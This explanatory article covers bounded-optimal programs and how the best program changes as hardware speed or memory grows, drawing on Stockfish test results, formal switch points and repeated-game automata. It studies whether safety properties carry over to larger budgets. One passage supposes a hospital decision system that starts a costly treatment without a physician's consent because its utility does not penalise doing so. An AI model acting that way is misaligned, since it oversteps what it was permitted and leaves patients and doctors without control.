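# How bounded-optimal programs change as hardware budgets grow, and whether their safety properties carry over

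## What is a bounded-optimal program, and what counts as its budget?

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs that have to act with limited computing power. A program meets the standard if no other program that the same machine can run would do better, on average, at the same task. Artificial intelligence researchers developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s to replace older standards that no real computer could meet. The best program depends on the machine, so a faster machine, or one with more memory, can have a different best program, which may behave differently. A check of a program's behaviour on small hardware may therefore not apply to the best program after an upgrade.

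Suppose a chess program is the best one for a limit of one second per move. With ten seconds, it will probably play better because it can look further ahead, but another program may make better use of the extra time. For example, discarding most lines of play after a glance may work best with one second, but with ten it misses good moves that a longer search of those lines would find.

The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine, face a version of this problem. They test changes in games at a short time limit, 10 seconds a side plus 0.1 seconds a move, and at a long one, 60 seconds plus 0.6. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) lists both settings. In February 2022 the developer Michael Chaly submitted search settings that a colleague had tuned at very long time limits. They made the engine follow forcing lines of play more deeply and more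 often, which takes time. According to the test record in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220217-1945* (2022), the new version lost the short match, with 1,194 wins, 1,398 losses and 2,376 draws. Over 30,000 games at the long limit, it won by 3.36 points (plus or minus 1.8) on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64%. At a very long limit it won 1,326 games and lost 1,127. A more recent retuning, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026), showed a similar pattern. It passed two tests at very long limits, but at the short limit it was an estimated 1.5 points weaker than the old settings, with a margin of error just as large.

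Marco Costalba, then the engine's maintainer, had offered an explanation ten years earlier in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20121105-0641* (2012). He said that raw speed matters more in short games and accuracy matters more in longer ones. The change that prompted his remark had gained 12 Elo points in very fast games and lost 10 in slower ones, but the loss was measured over only about 1,800 games, too few to confirm a difference of that size. Together, these matches show that the stronger of two programs can change with the time limit. They all compare two versions of one engine, though, and neither version is necessarily the best program at any time limit.

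### The formal definition

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) formalizes the idea. It first describes only the agent's behaviour, using an *agent function* that assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. A percept is whatever the agent receives from outside at one instant. The function also specifies when the agent acts. At many instants the assigned action is to do nothing, for instance because the agent is still computing.

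The *machine*, written M, is a fixed interpreter. In one time step it takes a program, the program's internal state and the newest percept, carries out a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. A *program*, written l, is anything that M can run, and the set of all such programs, L_M, is finite. Running l on M produces exactly one agent function, Agent(l, M). The functions that M can produce in this way are the feasible ones:

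Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

The set of functions feasible on M is much smaller than the set of computable functions. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is feasible on M only if some program running on M does so at the right moment.

To rank programs, the designer supplies a utility function U, which gives a number to each complete history of the environment. The program itself need not contain any representation of U. Let E be the set of environments that the agent might face, p(e) the probability of each one, and effects(f, e) the history that follows when an agent with function f acts in environment e. The *value* of a program is then its expected utility on that machine:

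V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) · U(effects(Agent(l, M), e)), summed over every e in E

and the *bounded-optimal program* is the one with the highest value among those that M can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every l in L_M

Russell and Subramanian illustrate bounded optimality with a chess computer that has 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, so the machine can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, of which far fewer play legal chess. Because the number is finite, at least one program has the best expected result under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which. Several programs may tie for best, and the definition doesn't require them to behave alike.

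Bounded optimality can be compared with three other standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, as though thinking took no time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that was right when it began to deliberate. For example, a chess program that searches every position to the end of the game finds the best move, but perhaps 10^50 times too late. A metalevel rational agent selects the best combination of computation and action for each decision, although making that selection also takes computation. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) restates all four standards. In its formulas, perfect rationality maximises over all agent functions, regardless of M, while bounded optimality maximises only over the programs that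 M can run. In a demanding environment, the perfectly rational function usually lies outside Feasible(M).

Because the maximum is over programs, "bounded-optimal" describes a whole program rather than a single move. *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, an online essay, illustrates this with an agent that must guess a fact about a message after seeing only a scrambled version that it has no time to unscramble. Its best strategy is to give the average answer every time. Some other answer would be better on any one message, but no program that fits the time limit could give the better answer across all messages. Readers objected that the essay's scrambling function can turn several messages into the same output, so the original message is not well defined; a one-to-one function that is hard to reverse would fix the example. A program can therefore take a poor action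 and still be bounded-optimal, and one good action is weak evidence of how the program acts elsewhere.

The term is older than these definitions. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, used "bounded optimality" for a property of reasoning systems: the system selects the available strategy with the greatest net value, counting both the quality of the answer and the harm done by waiting for it. His example is an automated system that monitors a patient with breathing trouble and must estimate the probability of some condition before deciding on a costly treatment. One estimation method is slow but eventually precise, while another uses a simplified model to give a usable figure early and improves little afterwards. At first the slow method has the higher net value, even though the patient is already gasping for breath and waiting does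 some harm. If the patient suddenly shows critical signs of poor oxygenation, the value of an answer falls much faster with delay, and the quick method becomes the better choice. Horvitz illustrated this with hand-drawn curves, not measurements. Russell and Subramanian changed what is selected, from a strategy for the current problem to a program for everything the agent may meet.

Herbert Simon's term "bounded rationality" is older and looser than "bounded optimality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted economists to replace their perfectly rational actor with one that has only the access to information and computing power of a real organism. The term now covers many accounts of how people do or should make decisions, most of which do not involve finding a best program.

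### Three changes of budget

"More compute" can refer to three different changes, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

An owner can run the old program on a machine with more speed or memory, which is the budget in this case. If kM is a machine with k times the speed or memory of M, the value of the program l goes from V(l, M, E) to V(l, kM, E). The agent function may change even though the code does not. Agent(l, kM) can differ from Agent(l, M) because a search that ran out of time on M may finish on kM and return a different move. Letting a trained language model produce a longer chain of reasoning before it answers also runs the same program with a larger budget, which here is inference compute (computation used when the model runs).

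Russell and Subramanian point out that in ordinary complexity theory, speeding up the machine is equivalent to letting the program run longer. The two differ when the value of an action depends on when it comes, because a program may control its own running time and trade it against the quality of its answer. The alternative to a faster machine would then be to slow down the whole environment. Tournament rules can in effect do that for a chess player by putting more time on the clock, but nobody can do it for Horvitz's patient.

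*Re-optimisation* means choosing the best program afresh for the new machine. The designer looks for the argmax of V(l, kM, E) over every program that kM can run, and that program may share no code with the old one. The budget is again speed, memory or time per decision. Real developers can only approximate this. In the 2025 source code of Stockfish, a comment marks certain search settings as having "proven non-linear scaling". The developers tuned them for games of 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds a move and longer, eighteen times the allowance of the short test, and anyone who changes them must test at such limits. In May 2025 Chaly withdrew a recently accepted change because, as he wrote in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250513-1832* (2025), it did not seem to scale to longer games.

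Memory can alter the outcome as much as speed does. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Abraham Neyman on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does. When two players with unlimited powers play a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium strategy. If each player is instead a simple automaton whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. The theorem links a change from cooperation to betrayal to memory size, though it concerns two players who respond to each other, not one program overtaking another on a fixed task.

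The remaining change is to retrain a model with more compute. Here the budget is training compute, which the developer uses before the program acts. Training is a search for a good program, and more of it does not by itself change which programs the machine can run. If the machine M and the task are fixed, l_opt stays the same and only the program that the search finds changes. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe automated machine learning similarly, treating the tool that looks for a good way to train a model as itself an agent that deliberates under a time limit. In practice, a developer with more training compute often also builds a larger model, which needs more computation for every answer. The training budget and the per-answer budget then grow together, and comparing the old model with the new one cannot separate their effects.

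A trained model also only approximates the best program. Russell and Subramanian proved a bound on the shortfall in value for agents that run through a fixed sequence of separately learned decision procedures. If each procedure is within ε of the best of its size, and each estimate of a procedure's quality is within ε_q of the truth, then with high probability the agent's value is at most ε + 2ε_q below the optimum. The theorem covers only agents of this kind, and it limits only the difference in value. Two programs with almost the same value can still act quite differently.

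### Discontinuity, safety properties and transfer

A *behavioural discontinuity* is a large change in what an agent does caused by a small relative change in its budget. Testing for one requires thresholds for "large" and "small", such as a 50-percentage-point change in how often the agent takes some action when its budget grows by 10%.

The word "relative" matters because testers often leave wide gaps between budgets. Suppose a chess program sacrifices a piece in 5% of games at one second a move and in 95% at ten seconds. Getting from one second to ten takes about 24 successive increases of 10%. If the sacrifice rate rose evenly over those steps, each added less than four percentage points, and by the tester's rule there was no discontinuity. Another program might stay at 5% up to some budget in between and then jump to 95%, but it would get the same results at one and ten seconds. A further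 test at three seconds would probably distinguish the two, since the gradual program would sacrifice a piece in about 48% of games and the abrupt one in either 5% or 95%. The Stockfish results have the same limitation. The short and long limits differ sixfold, and the reversal between them does not show how abruptly the ranking changed. The results also record scores, which can change without a sharp change in a program's style of play.

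Horvitz's related condition, bounded discontinuity, requires that a given small change in resources change the value of the computation by no more than a stated amount. An agent can satisfy it while its behaviour changes abruptly, because two programs of equal value may do different things at the budget where one overtakes the other. Russell and Subramanian speculated that on a very small machine, a slight change in speed or size could significantly alter the best program design. For larger machines still too weak to compute perfect decisions, they expected designs that satisfy a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, to stay stable over a fairly wide range, but they offered no proof of either claim.

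A *safety property* is a condition on behaviour that can hold or fail regardless of the program's score. For Horvitz's hospital system, one such property might be never starting the costly treatment without a physician's consent. Formally, the property is a set S of acceptable agent functions, and a program l is safe on M if Agent(l, M) belongs to S. The definition of l_opt uses V but not S. If U does not penalise acting without consent, and asking for consent takes time, the program with the highest value may well not ask.

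A safety property *transfers* if its holding at one budget implies that it holds at a larger one. Passing a test on each machine does not establish transfer, because the two passes could have unrelated causes. The claim to prove depends on which budget changed. For an unaltered program on faster hardware, the claim is that if Agent(l, M) is in S, then so is Agent(l, kM), and an engineer can at least study a single piece of code to find out. After re-optimisation, the claim is about two programs that may share nothing except the task they were chosen for. If several programs tie for best on kM, the claim must cover all of them or specify which one the designer will pick. After retraining, the claim is about whatever program the larger search finds, which need not be a best program.

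## Why can the best program change abruptly when the machine gets faster?

Every program has a curve that shows how much value it would achieve at each machine speed. A program that answers after a brief search does tolerably on slow hardware and gains little from an upgrade, so its curve soon levels off. A program that searches thoroughly may achieve nothing until the machine is fast enough to finish the search in time, but its curve may then climb higher. At any given speed, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest curve. When another program's curve rises above it, that program becomes the bounded-optimal one, and the speed at which the two curves cross is a switch point.

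Both programs earn the same value where their curves cross, so a designer who watches only the best score sees no jump, only a possible bend. The overtaking curve must be at least as steep as the other at that point, so if the curves are smooth, the curve of best scores can become steeper there but never flatter. The behaviour can still jump, because a machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and the best one either stays the same or is replaced by another. The change in behaviour may be tiny if the two programs differ in one search setting, and large if one searches and the other follows a fixed rule.

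### Why the upper edge does not fall

Write V*(M) for the height of the edge, the largest V(l, M, E) that any program l reaches on machine M. Suppose that the faster machine kM can imitate M: for every program l on M, some program l′ on kM produces exactly the same agent function. Then everything feasible on M is also feasible on kM. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so

Feasible(M) ⊆ Feasible(kM), and therefore V*(kM) ≥ V*(M)

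The program l′ can usually imitate l by doing what l would have done and then idling for the time it has saved. It needs a clock or a counting loop, and enough memory to hold the extra instructions. The utility function must also not penalize the hardware itself, for example for its electricity use.

The guarantee applies only to the value of the best program at each speed, so a fixed program can do worse on a faster machine. Suppose a pedestrian signal times its green light by counting instructions. On a processor twice as fast, the same code gives people half as long to cross, so its value falls. The best program for the new processor does at least as well as the old code did on the old one, because one of the candidates is the old code with a delay added.

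### Three rules with a deadline or a running cost

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision rules. Each rule has a quality, which is the expected reward from acting on its recommendation, and a running time on the original machine. Rule r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. On a machine s times as fast, each running time is divided by s.

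Suppose the agent has a deadline of 2 seconds. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, the best program needs only one rule, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. At speed 1, only the quick rule finishes. The middle rule needs a speed of 5/2 = 2.5, and the slow rule needs 7/2 = 3.5. The best value is therefore 0.2 from speed 1, 0.5 from speed 2.5 and 0.7 from speed 3.5. Here the value jumps whenever the best program changes, because a rule that misses the deadline even slightly has no value.

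Their main application, an automated mail sorter, gives a sense of how much the behaviour changes. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and a wrongly sorted one 0, so quality is the share of letters that go to the right bin. If a rule that gets 50% right replaces one that gets 20% right, at least 30% of the letters must go to a different bin. The share may be much higher, since the two rules may send the same letter to different wrong bins.

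We now replace the deadline with a penalty of 0.2 for every second the agent spends computing. The agent can also do nothing, which takes no time and is worth 0. The best program is then the single option with the highest quality after the time penalty. In this example, each rule's quality is exactly 0.1 for every second of its original running time, so a rule of quality q originally takes 10q seconds. On a machine s times as fast, it is worth q − 0.2 × 10q/s, or q(1 − 2/s).

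| Speed | Do nothing | Quick rule | Middle rule | Slow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.200 | −0.500 | −0.700 |
| 1.9 | 0 | −0.011 | −0.026 | −0.037 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.350 |

Below speed 2, every rule has a negative net value, so the best program does nothing. Above speed 2, the slow rule is best, and neither of the other two is best over any range of speeds. The best value rises continuously from 0 at speed 2, following 0.7 − 1.4/s, where s is the speed. Increasing the speed by 10%, from 1.9 to 2.09, raises this value by only 0.03, but the agent switches from never acting to always acting after about three and a half seconds of computing. This change easily meets the earlier test for a behavioural discontinuity.

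Whether the best program skips two rules depends on the numbers. A rule with quality q′ and running time t′ overtakes a quicker one with quality q and running time t at the speed 0.2(t′ − t)/(q′ − q). That speed is 2 for each step from doing nothing to the quick rule, from quick to middle, and from middle to slow. If the qualities were 0.3, 0.55 and 0.7, each further second of computing would add less quality than the one before. The best program would then change to the quick rule at speed 1.33, the middle rule at 2.4 and the slow rule at 2.67. With diminishing returns, the changes come one at a time, but each still replaces one rule with another.

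### Ties

In a third version, the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. A program may run several rules in turn, and when the deadline arrives the agent acts on the best rule that has finished. Running the quick rule before a slower one provides an early answer but delays the better one. If a program runs the quick, middle and slow rules in that order at speed 1, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds, so the slow rule never finishes in time. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, when the agent uses the quick rule, worth 0.2. It falls after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, when the agent uses the middle rule, worth 0.5. The program's expected value is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

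Russell and Subramanian prove that some best sequence always runs its rules in increasing order of quality, which leaves seven candidates.

| Program | Value at speed 1 | Value at speed 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| quick (r1) | 0.16 | 0.173 |
| middle (r2) | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| slow (r3) | 0.21 | 0.373 |
| quick, middle (r1r2) | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| quick, slow (r1r3) | 0.21 | 0.373 |
| middle, slow (r2r3) | 0.25 | 0.373 |
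| quick, middle, slow (r1r2r3) | 0.25 | 0.347 |

Four programs tie for best at speed 1. Russell and Subramanian mention only r1r2 as optimal, when they compare it with a universal program built from the same rules, but the other three score the same, and the four do not all behave alike. For example, r1r2 differs from the middle rule alone in two cases. If the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds (30% of episodes), r1r2 acts on the quick rule's answer, while the middle rule alone has not finished. If the deadline falls between 5 and 7 seconds (20% of episodes), the middle rule alone has finished, while r1r2 still has only the quick rule's answer. The early answers add 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to r1r2's score, and the delay subtracts 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.06. Knowing that an agent is bounded-optimal is therefore not enough to predict what it does in up to half of all episodes.

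Ties between programs also affect how abrupt a switch is. The slow rule overtakes the middle rule at speed 1.2, where both earn 0.292. Replacing the middle rule with the slow one at that speed raises the share of episodes without any answer from 42% to 58%. But the program that runs the middle rule and then the slow one ties for best on both sides of the switch point, so a designer who had chosen it would not need to replace it there. Its behaviour would change gradually. Just above speed 1.2, its slow rule finishes only if the deadline comes as late as possible, and at speed 1.32 it finishes in time in about 9% of episodes.

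Programs with stages can also score higher than any single rule. Russell and Subramanian simulated the mail sorter with letters arriving at random, using neural networks of different running times as the rules. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7%. When letters came every one to four seconds on average, a few short networks worked better than a single longer one.

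### Time pressure in intensive care

Changing the urgency of a decision has much the same effect as changing the speed of the machine. In Horvitz's hospital example, the slow method is a simulation that estimates a probability by weighted random sampling. The quicker method drops the less important dependencies from the model of the patient. A third option is a default rule, a stored recommendation that is ready almost at once and never improves. If the patient's blood pressure suddenly drops sharply, the default rule may be the best choice, even though either calculation would be worth more without the delay.

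Horvitz accounts for delay by multiplying the value of the answer by a discount factor that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as time passes. For each method, the product rises while the answer improves, then falls once the loss from delay outweighs the gain from further precision. The system should choose the method with the highest peak and stop calculating when it reaches that peak.

Horvitz gives no figures for these curves, so the ones here are only illustrative. After t minutes, the simulation's answer is worth 1 − e^(−0.1t) and the simplified model's is worth 0.6(1 − e^(−t)). The default rule's answer is worth 0.2 from the start. The discount factor halves at regular intervals.

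| Time for the value of an answer to halve | Simulation | Simplified model | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 10 minutes | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 30 seconds | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Each method is best in one row. The simulation and the simplified model are equally good when the halving time is about 27 minutes, where each peaks at 0.53. The best plan is to run the simulation for 16 minutes if the halving time is slightly longer, and the simplified model for less than four minutes if it is slightly shorter. Doubling the machine's speed would affect the choice between these two methods in the same way as doubling the halving time. A hardware upgrade could therefore change the best method from the simplified model to the simulation for a patient in the same condition.

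Horvitz wants reasoning under limited resources to have several properties. Value dominance means that, over some ranges of resources, having more always increases value. Value continuity means that value changes without jumps as resources grow from nothing to the amount a complete analysis needs. Because computers work in discrete steps, he also accepts bounded discontinuity, the weaker condition described earlier. If a reasoner has value continuity and always chooses the best available strategy, the value of its answers approaches that of the complete analysis as its resources approach the full amount.

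The three-rule example shows how little the two continuity conditions restrict behaviour. With a deadline, value jumps by 0.3 at speed 2.5, so the agent violates value continuity and any jump limit smaller than 0.3. With the time penalty of 0.2 a second, value never rises by more than 0.035 when speed increases by 0.1, so the agent would meet even a strict limit although it changes from doing nothing to acting in every episode.

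### What continuity guarantees

Claude Berge's maximum theorem, from 1959, shows how the best achievable payoff can vary continuously while the best choice jumps. It applies to choosing the best option from a set while some outside quantity, such as machine speed, varies. The payoff must depend continuously on both the option and the outside quantity. The set of options must be bounded, contain its own limits, and change continuously if it changes at all. Under these conditions the best payoff varies continuously, but the best options satisfy a weaker condition. If a sequence of speeds approaches a given speed, and best options at those speeds converge to a limit, then that limit is a best option at the given speed.

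A program can therefore suddenly stop being one of the best, but a new one cannot take over without first tying with the old one. In the running-cost example, doing nothing is the only best program below speed 2 and the slow rule is the only one above it, while at speed 2 both tie with the other two rules. For a finite list of programs, the conditions require only that each program's value change continuously with machine speed. A known deadline violates this requirement because the middle rule's value jumps from 0 to 0.5 at speed 2.5. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any time within a 10-second period, the jumps disappear, because a slightly faster machine only slightly raises the chance that a rule finishes in time.

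If exactly one option is best at every speed, the theorem implies that this option also varies continuously. Economists often secure uniqueness by assuming that any two options can be blended and that the blend is worth more than the worse one. This assumption generally fails for programs, since joining half of one chess program to half of another generally doesn't produce a chess program. A designer could instead toss a coin to choose between two programs, but the expected value of the toss is only the average of their values, so on either side of a switch point the better program alone beats every such mixture.

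There are tasks where the best option does vary continuously. In the mail-sorter simulation, Russell and Subramanian assume that a network with running time x sorts a share 1 − e^(−0.9x) of letters correctly. Suppose that networks of every running time exist and that computing costs 0.2 a second. Setting the gain from slightly more running time equal to its cost gives a best running time, measured on the original machine, of

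x = ln(4.5s)/0.9, for speeds s above 0.22

The best running time grows smoothly from zero, by about 0.77 seconds each time the machine's speed doubles. The share of letters sorted correctly is 1 − 0.22/s, where s is the speed and 0.22 is rounded to two decimal places. Raising the speed from 2 to 2.2 increases this share from 88.9% to 89.9%. The networks used at those two speeds must therefore disagree on at least about 1% of letters, and they could disagree on about 21% if they make their mistakes on different letters. So a smooth change in running time and accuracy does not ensure an equally small change in behaviour.

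### When the best choice moves in one direction

Donald Topkis showed that the best choice never moves down as an outside quantity grows, provided that the options can be ordered and the advantage of a higher option over a lower one grows with that quantity. This holds even if the payoffs aren't smooth or there are only a few options.

This condition holds for agents that run a single rule and lose utility for the time it takes. The advantage of a rule that needs more computation over one that needs less is its extra quality minus the utility lost to its extra running time. A faster machine reduces that loss without affecting the quality. So, apart from ties, the best rule on a faster machine never needs less computation than the best rule on a slower one, whatever the rules' qualities. But the theorem doesn't limit how much more computation the new best rule can need, so it allows the jump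 from doing nothing to the slow rule.

Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choice to move in only one direction as the budget grows. For options in a single line, it amounts to single crossing: if a higher option beats a lower one at some budget, it also does so at every larger budget. Without single crossing, the best choice from some subset of the options would move the wrong way. When an option has several parts, such as a chess program's search depth and the detail with which it evaluates each position, increasing one part must also not make it less worthwhile to increase another. Search depth and evaluation detail compete for the same computing time, so the condition may well fail.

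If no two programs' curves cross more than once, a program that is best at some speed is best over one unbroken range of speeds. If it is best at two speeds, no other program can be better at a speed between them, because the two programs' curves would then have to cross twice.

Without single crossing, a program that has been overtaken can become optimal again at a higher speed. One example, with the same 2-second deadline, is the program that runs the quick rule and then the slow one. From speed 1 it earns 0.2, the most any program can earn until speed 2.5, when the middle rule overtakes it. From speed 4.5 it finishes both rules in time, earns 0.7 and is again among the best. A tester who found it optimal at speeds 2 and 5 therefore couldn't assume it was optimal at speed 3.

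Someone deciding whether to replace one machine with another doesn't need a result that covers every speed. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, relax the earlier conditions for comparisons between just two situations. Their method constructs an artificial problem that lies between the two real ones. The result does not establish what is best at intermediate speeds.

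All these results require the options to be ordered, and programs in general have no obvious order. Search depth has a natural one, but a designer choosing between a search program and a table of stored answers first has to decide what "higher" means.

### Does the switching ever end?

In the three-rule examples, no program does better than the slow rule once the machine is fast enough. This holds from speed 3.5 upwards with the 2-second deadline, and from speed 2 upwards with the running cost. Two theorems in computation theory might suggest that richer tasks don't settle on a best program in this way.

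For any ordinary time limit, a large enough increase lets a computer solve new problems. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. If the limit is f(n), where n is the length of the input, there is a yes-or-no problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in time proportional to f(n) log f(n), but not in any time that grows more slowly than f(n). On models closer to real hardware, such as the random-access machine, multiplying the limit by a constant is enough to make new problems solvable. By the gap theorem, some artificial time limits can be increased enormously without making any new problem solvable, but such limits do not arise in practice.

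The hierarchy theorem implies that no time limit is enough for every task an agent could face, but not that the best program for a given task keeps changing. The proof constructs a problem specifically so that no program within a given time limit can solve it, and an agent's task need not contain anything like that problem. The theorem also concerns the worst case as inputs grow without limit, whereas many agents only receive inputs up to some length. Even if value rises indefinitely with speed, the best program could stay the same, because one algorithm that works on inputs of every length can finish longer ones before the deadline as the machine gets faster.

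Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 comes closer to a case where the best program keeps changing forever. For any computable margin chosen in advance, there are yes-or-no functions for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by that margin on all but finitely many inputs. The replacement can be improved in the same way, so no program is fastest. Almost all computable yes-or-no functions are like this, in one topological sense of "almost all", although particular functions may still have a fastest program.

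The theorem is compatible with the existence of bounded-optimal programs, because each machine holds only finitely many programs and the faster rivals may be too long to fit. The finitely many exceptions could also include every input the agent will ever meet. If upgrades kept adding memory as well as speed, and inputs kept getting longer, a designer might have to keep replacing the program. Even then, all the programs would compute the same function, so the agent's behaviour would change only in that it answered sooner and could answer longer inputs in time.

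If some machine is fast enough to run the perfectly rational agent function, switching programs must eventually stop mattering to the score. The upper edge is flat beyond that speed, and every faster machine that can imitate this one can match its score. Switching can also go on forever while its effects shrink. In the mail sorter with networks of every running time, each increase in speed makes a slightly longer network the best one. By speed 20 the best network misplaces only 1.1% of letters. Later best networks misplace no more than that, so any of them can disagree with it on at most 2.2% of letters.

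That limit exists because each letter has one right bin. More generally, suppose the right action in every episode is worth at least g more than any other. A program whose value is within ε of perfect then chooses wrongly in at most a fraction ε/g of episodes, and two such programs disagree in at most 2ε/g. If two actions are tied for best, g is zero and the limit disappears. A sorter with two equally good routes to the same bin could change routes at every upgrade without affecting its score, even if a safety property required it to always use the same one.

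## In which models has the change of strategy been calculated exactly?

Finding a switch point exactly requires knowing how well every program that fits the machine would perform, which is possible only for simple machines and simple tasks. Theorists have done this, at least in part, for four kinds of agent: automata that play repeated games, programs that prove theorems about each other, decision-makers who give up some reward to get information, and people who limit how much they think.

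### Automata that cannot count the rounds

In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. If they play exactly 100 rounds, defecting is always better in round 100 because the opponent cannot respond afterward. Both will therefore defect in round 100 whatever happened before, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to round 1. In every equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player could earn more by switching alone), players with no computational limits defect in every round and earn 100 points each, although they would have earned 200 each by always cooperating.

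This reasoning works only if the players know when round 100 has arrived. A finite automaton, a very simple model of a computer, may be unable to count that far because it has a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the next state depends on the current state and the opponent's latest move. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs only two states, one for each move.

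Counting the rounds takes many more states. Against tit-for-tat, the only way to earn more than 200 points is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 99 × 2 + 3 = 201. Tit-for-tat cooperates in all of those 99 rounds, so the automaton's input never changes and only its own state can distinguish one round from another. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same moves and never defect. It therefore needs 99 different cooperating states and one defecting state. An automaton with only 99 states could defect in rounds 99 and 100 instead, but tit-for-tat would also defect in round 100, so the total would be 98 × 2 + 3 + 1 = 200, the same as for cooperating throughout.

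Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium if each is limited to 99 states, but not if each is allowed 100. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of course slides on a 1994 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, gives the general rule. In a game of n rounds, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium as long as the automata have at least 2 states and fewer than n.

Neyman's theorem, first published in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), allows cooperation among automata with far more memory, but it takes more elaborate strategies. According to the slides, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis fill up the memory that a player might otherwise use for counting. Each player begins by playing a random sequence of moves, its "business card". The players then spend the same number of rounds evening out the scores. After that they cooperate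 for long stretches, and from time to time each proves that it remembers both cards by playing a combination of them. Any mistake leads to defection for the rest of the game.

An automaton needs states for every card it might receive, and these take up nearly all its states. To defect in the last round after one particular card, it would need states for counting rounds, and it would have to take them from other cards. It would gain a point when that card came up, which is rare, but lose many points whenever it received a card whose states had been reused for counting.

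The cards are also why the limit on memory is exponential in the number of rounds. A card of d moves can take 2^d forms, so a card of about 10 moves fills a machine with a thousand states, and a card of about 20 moves fills one with a million. With 2^50 states, or about 10^15, each card would be about 50 moves long, and exchanging cards and evening out the scores would use up all 100 rounds.

Let T be the number of rounds and m the number of states of the smaller automaton. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states that, as games get longer, there are equilibria arbitrarily close to full cooperation if m keeps growing but log m / T shrinks towards zero. A narrower 1985 version required both automata to have between T^(1/k) and T^k states for some whole number k. In long enough games, an equilibrium then comes within 1/k of the cooperative payoff per round. Neyman's *Finitely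 Repeated Games with Finite Automata* confirms that limiting one player is enough, provided that each has at least T states.

For large automata, Neyman shows that if both have at least e^(cT) states, for some constant c, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for unlimited players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2^T − 1 states are enough, one for each possible sequence of the opponent's past moves. For 100 rounds that is about 1.3 × 10^30 states. The tit-for-tat equilibrium therefore fails at exactly 100 states, and only defection remains in equilibrium at 1.3 × 10^30, but the theorems don't establish where in between the last nearly cooperative equilibrium disappears.

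These numbers are small when converted to bits. Seven bits of memory can distinguish 128 states, enough to count 100 rounds, and 100 bits can distinguish more than 10^30. Almost any real computer has far more working memory than that. However, the model does not count the size of the table of transitions between states, and no computer could store that table for an arbitrary strategy with 10^30 states.

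A simpler game has a single exact threshold, at 100 states. In each of up to 100 rounds, two players choose whether to continue or stop. If both continue, each earns 3 points. If either stops, the game ends. A player who stops alone earns 5 points and the other earns nothing, and if both stop, each earns 1. If each player's automaton has at most 99 states, it is an equilibrium for both to continue to the end and earn 300 points each. Stopping alone in round 99 would earn only 98 × 3 + 5 = 299. Stopping alone in round 100 would earn 302, but requires 100 states. When 100 states are available, the only equilibrium is for both to stop in round 1 and earn 1 point each.

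A memory increase of about 1% therefore changes the most cooperative equilibrium from 100 rounds of continuing to none, and its payoff from 300 to 1. The previous section showed that the best value cannot fall when a machine improves, but that result assumed a fixed environment, and here each player is part of the other's environment. Giving just one player the extra state is enough to cause the change. That player would stop in round 100, so the other would do better to stop in round 99, and the same reasoning leads back to round 1. Stopping at once is an equilibrium at every memory size, though, so players with memory below the threshold can cooperate but will not necessarily do so.

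Extra memory can also allow an automaton to predict its opponent. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) studies infinitely repeated zero-sum games between two automata, the smaller with k states and the larger with m. One example is matching pennies, in which both players show heads or tails, and the larger automaton wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The larger automaton has no lasting advantage if m grows more slowly than an exponential function of k, but it wins almost every round if m is about 2^k or more.

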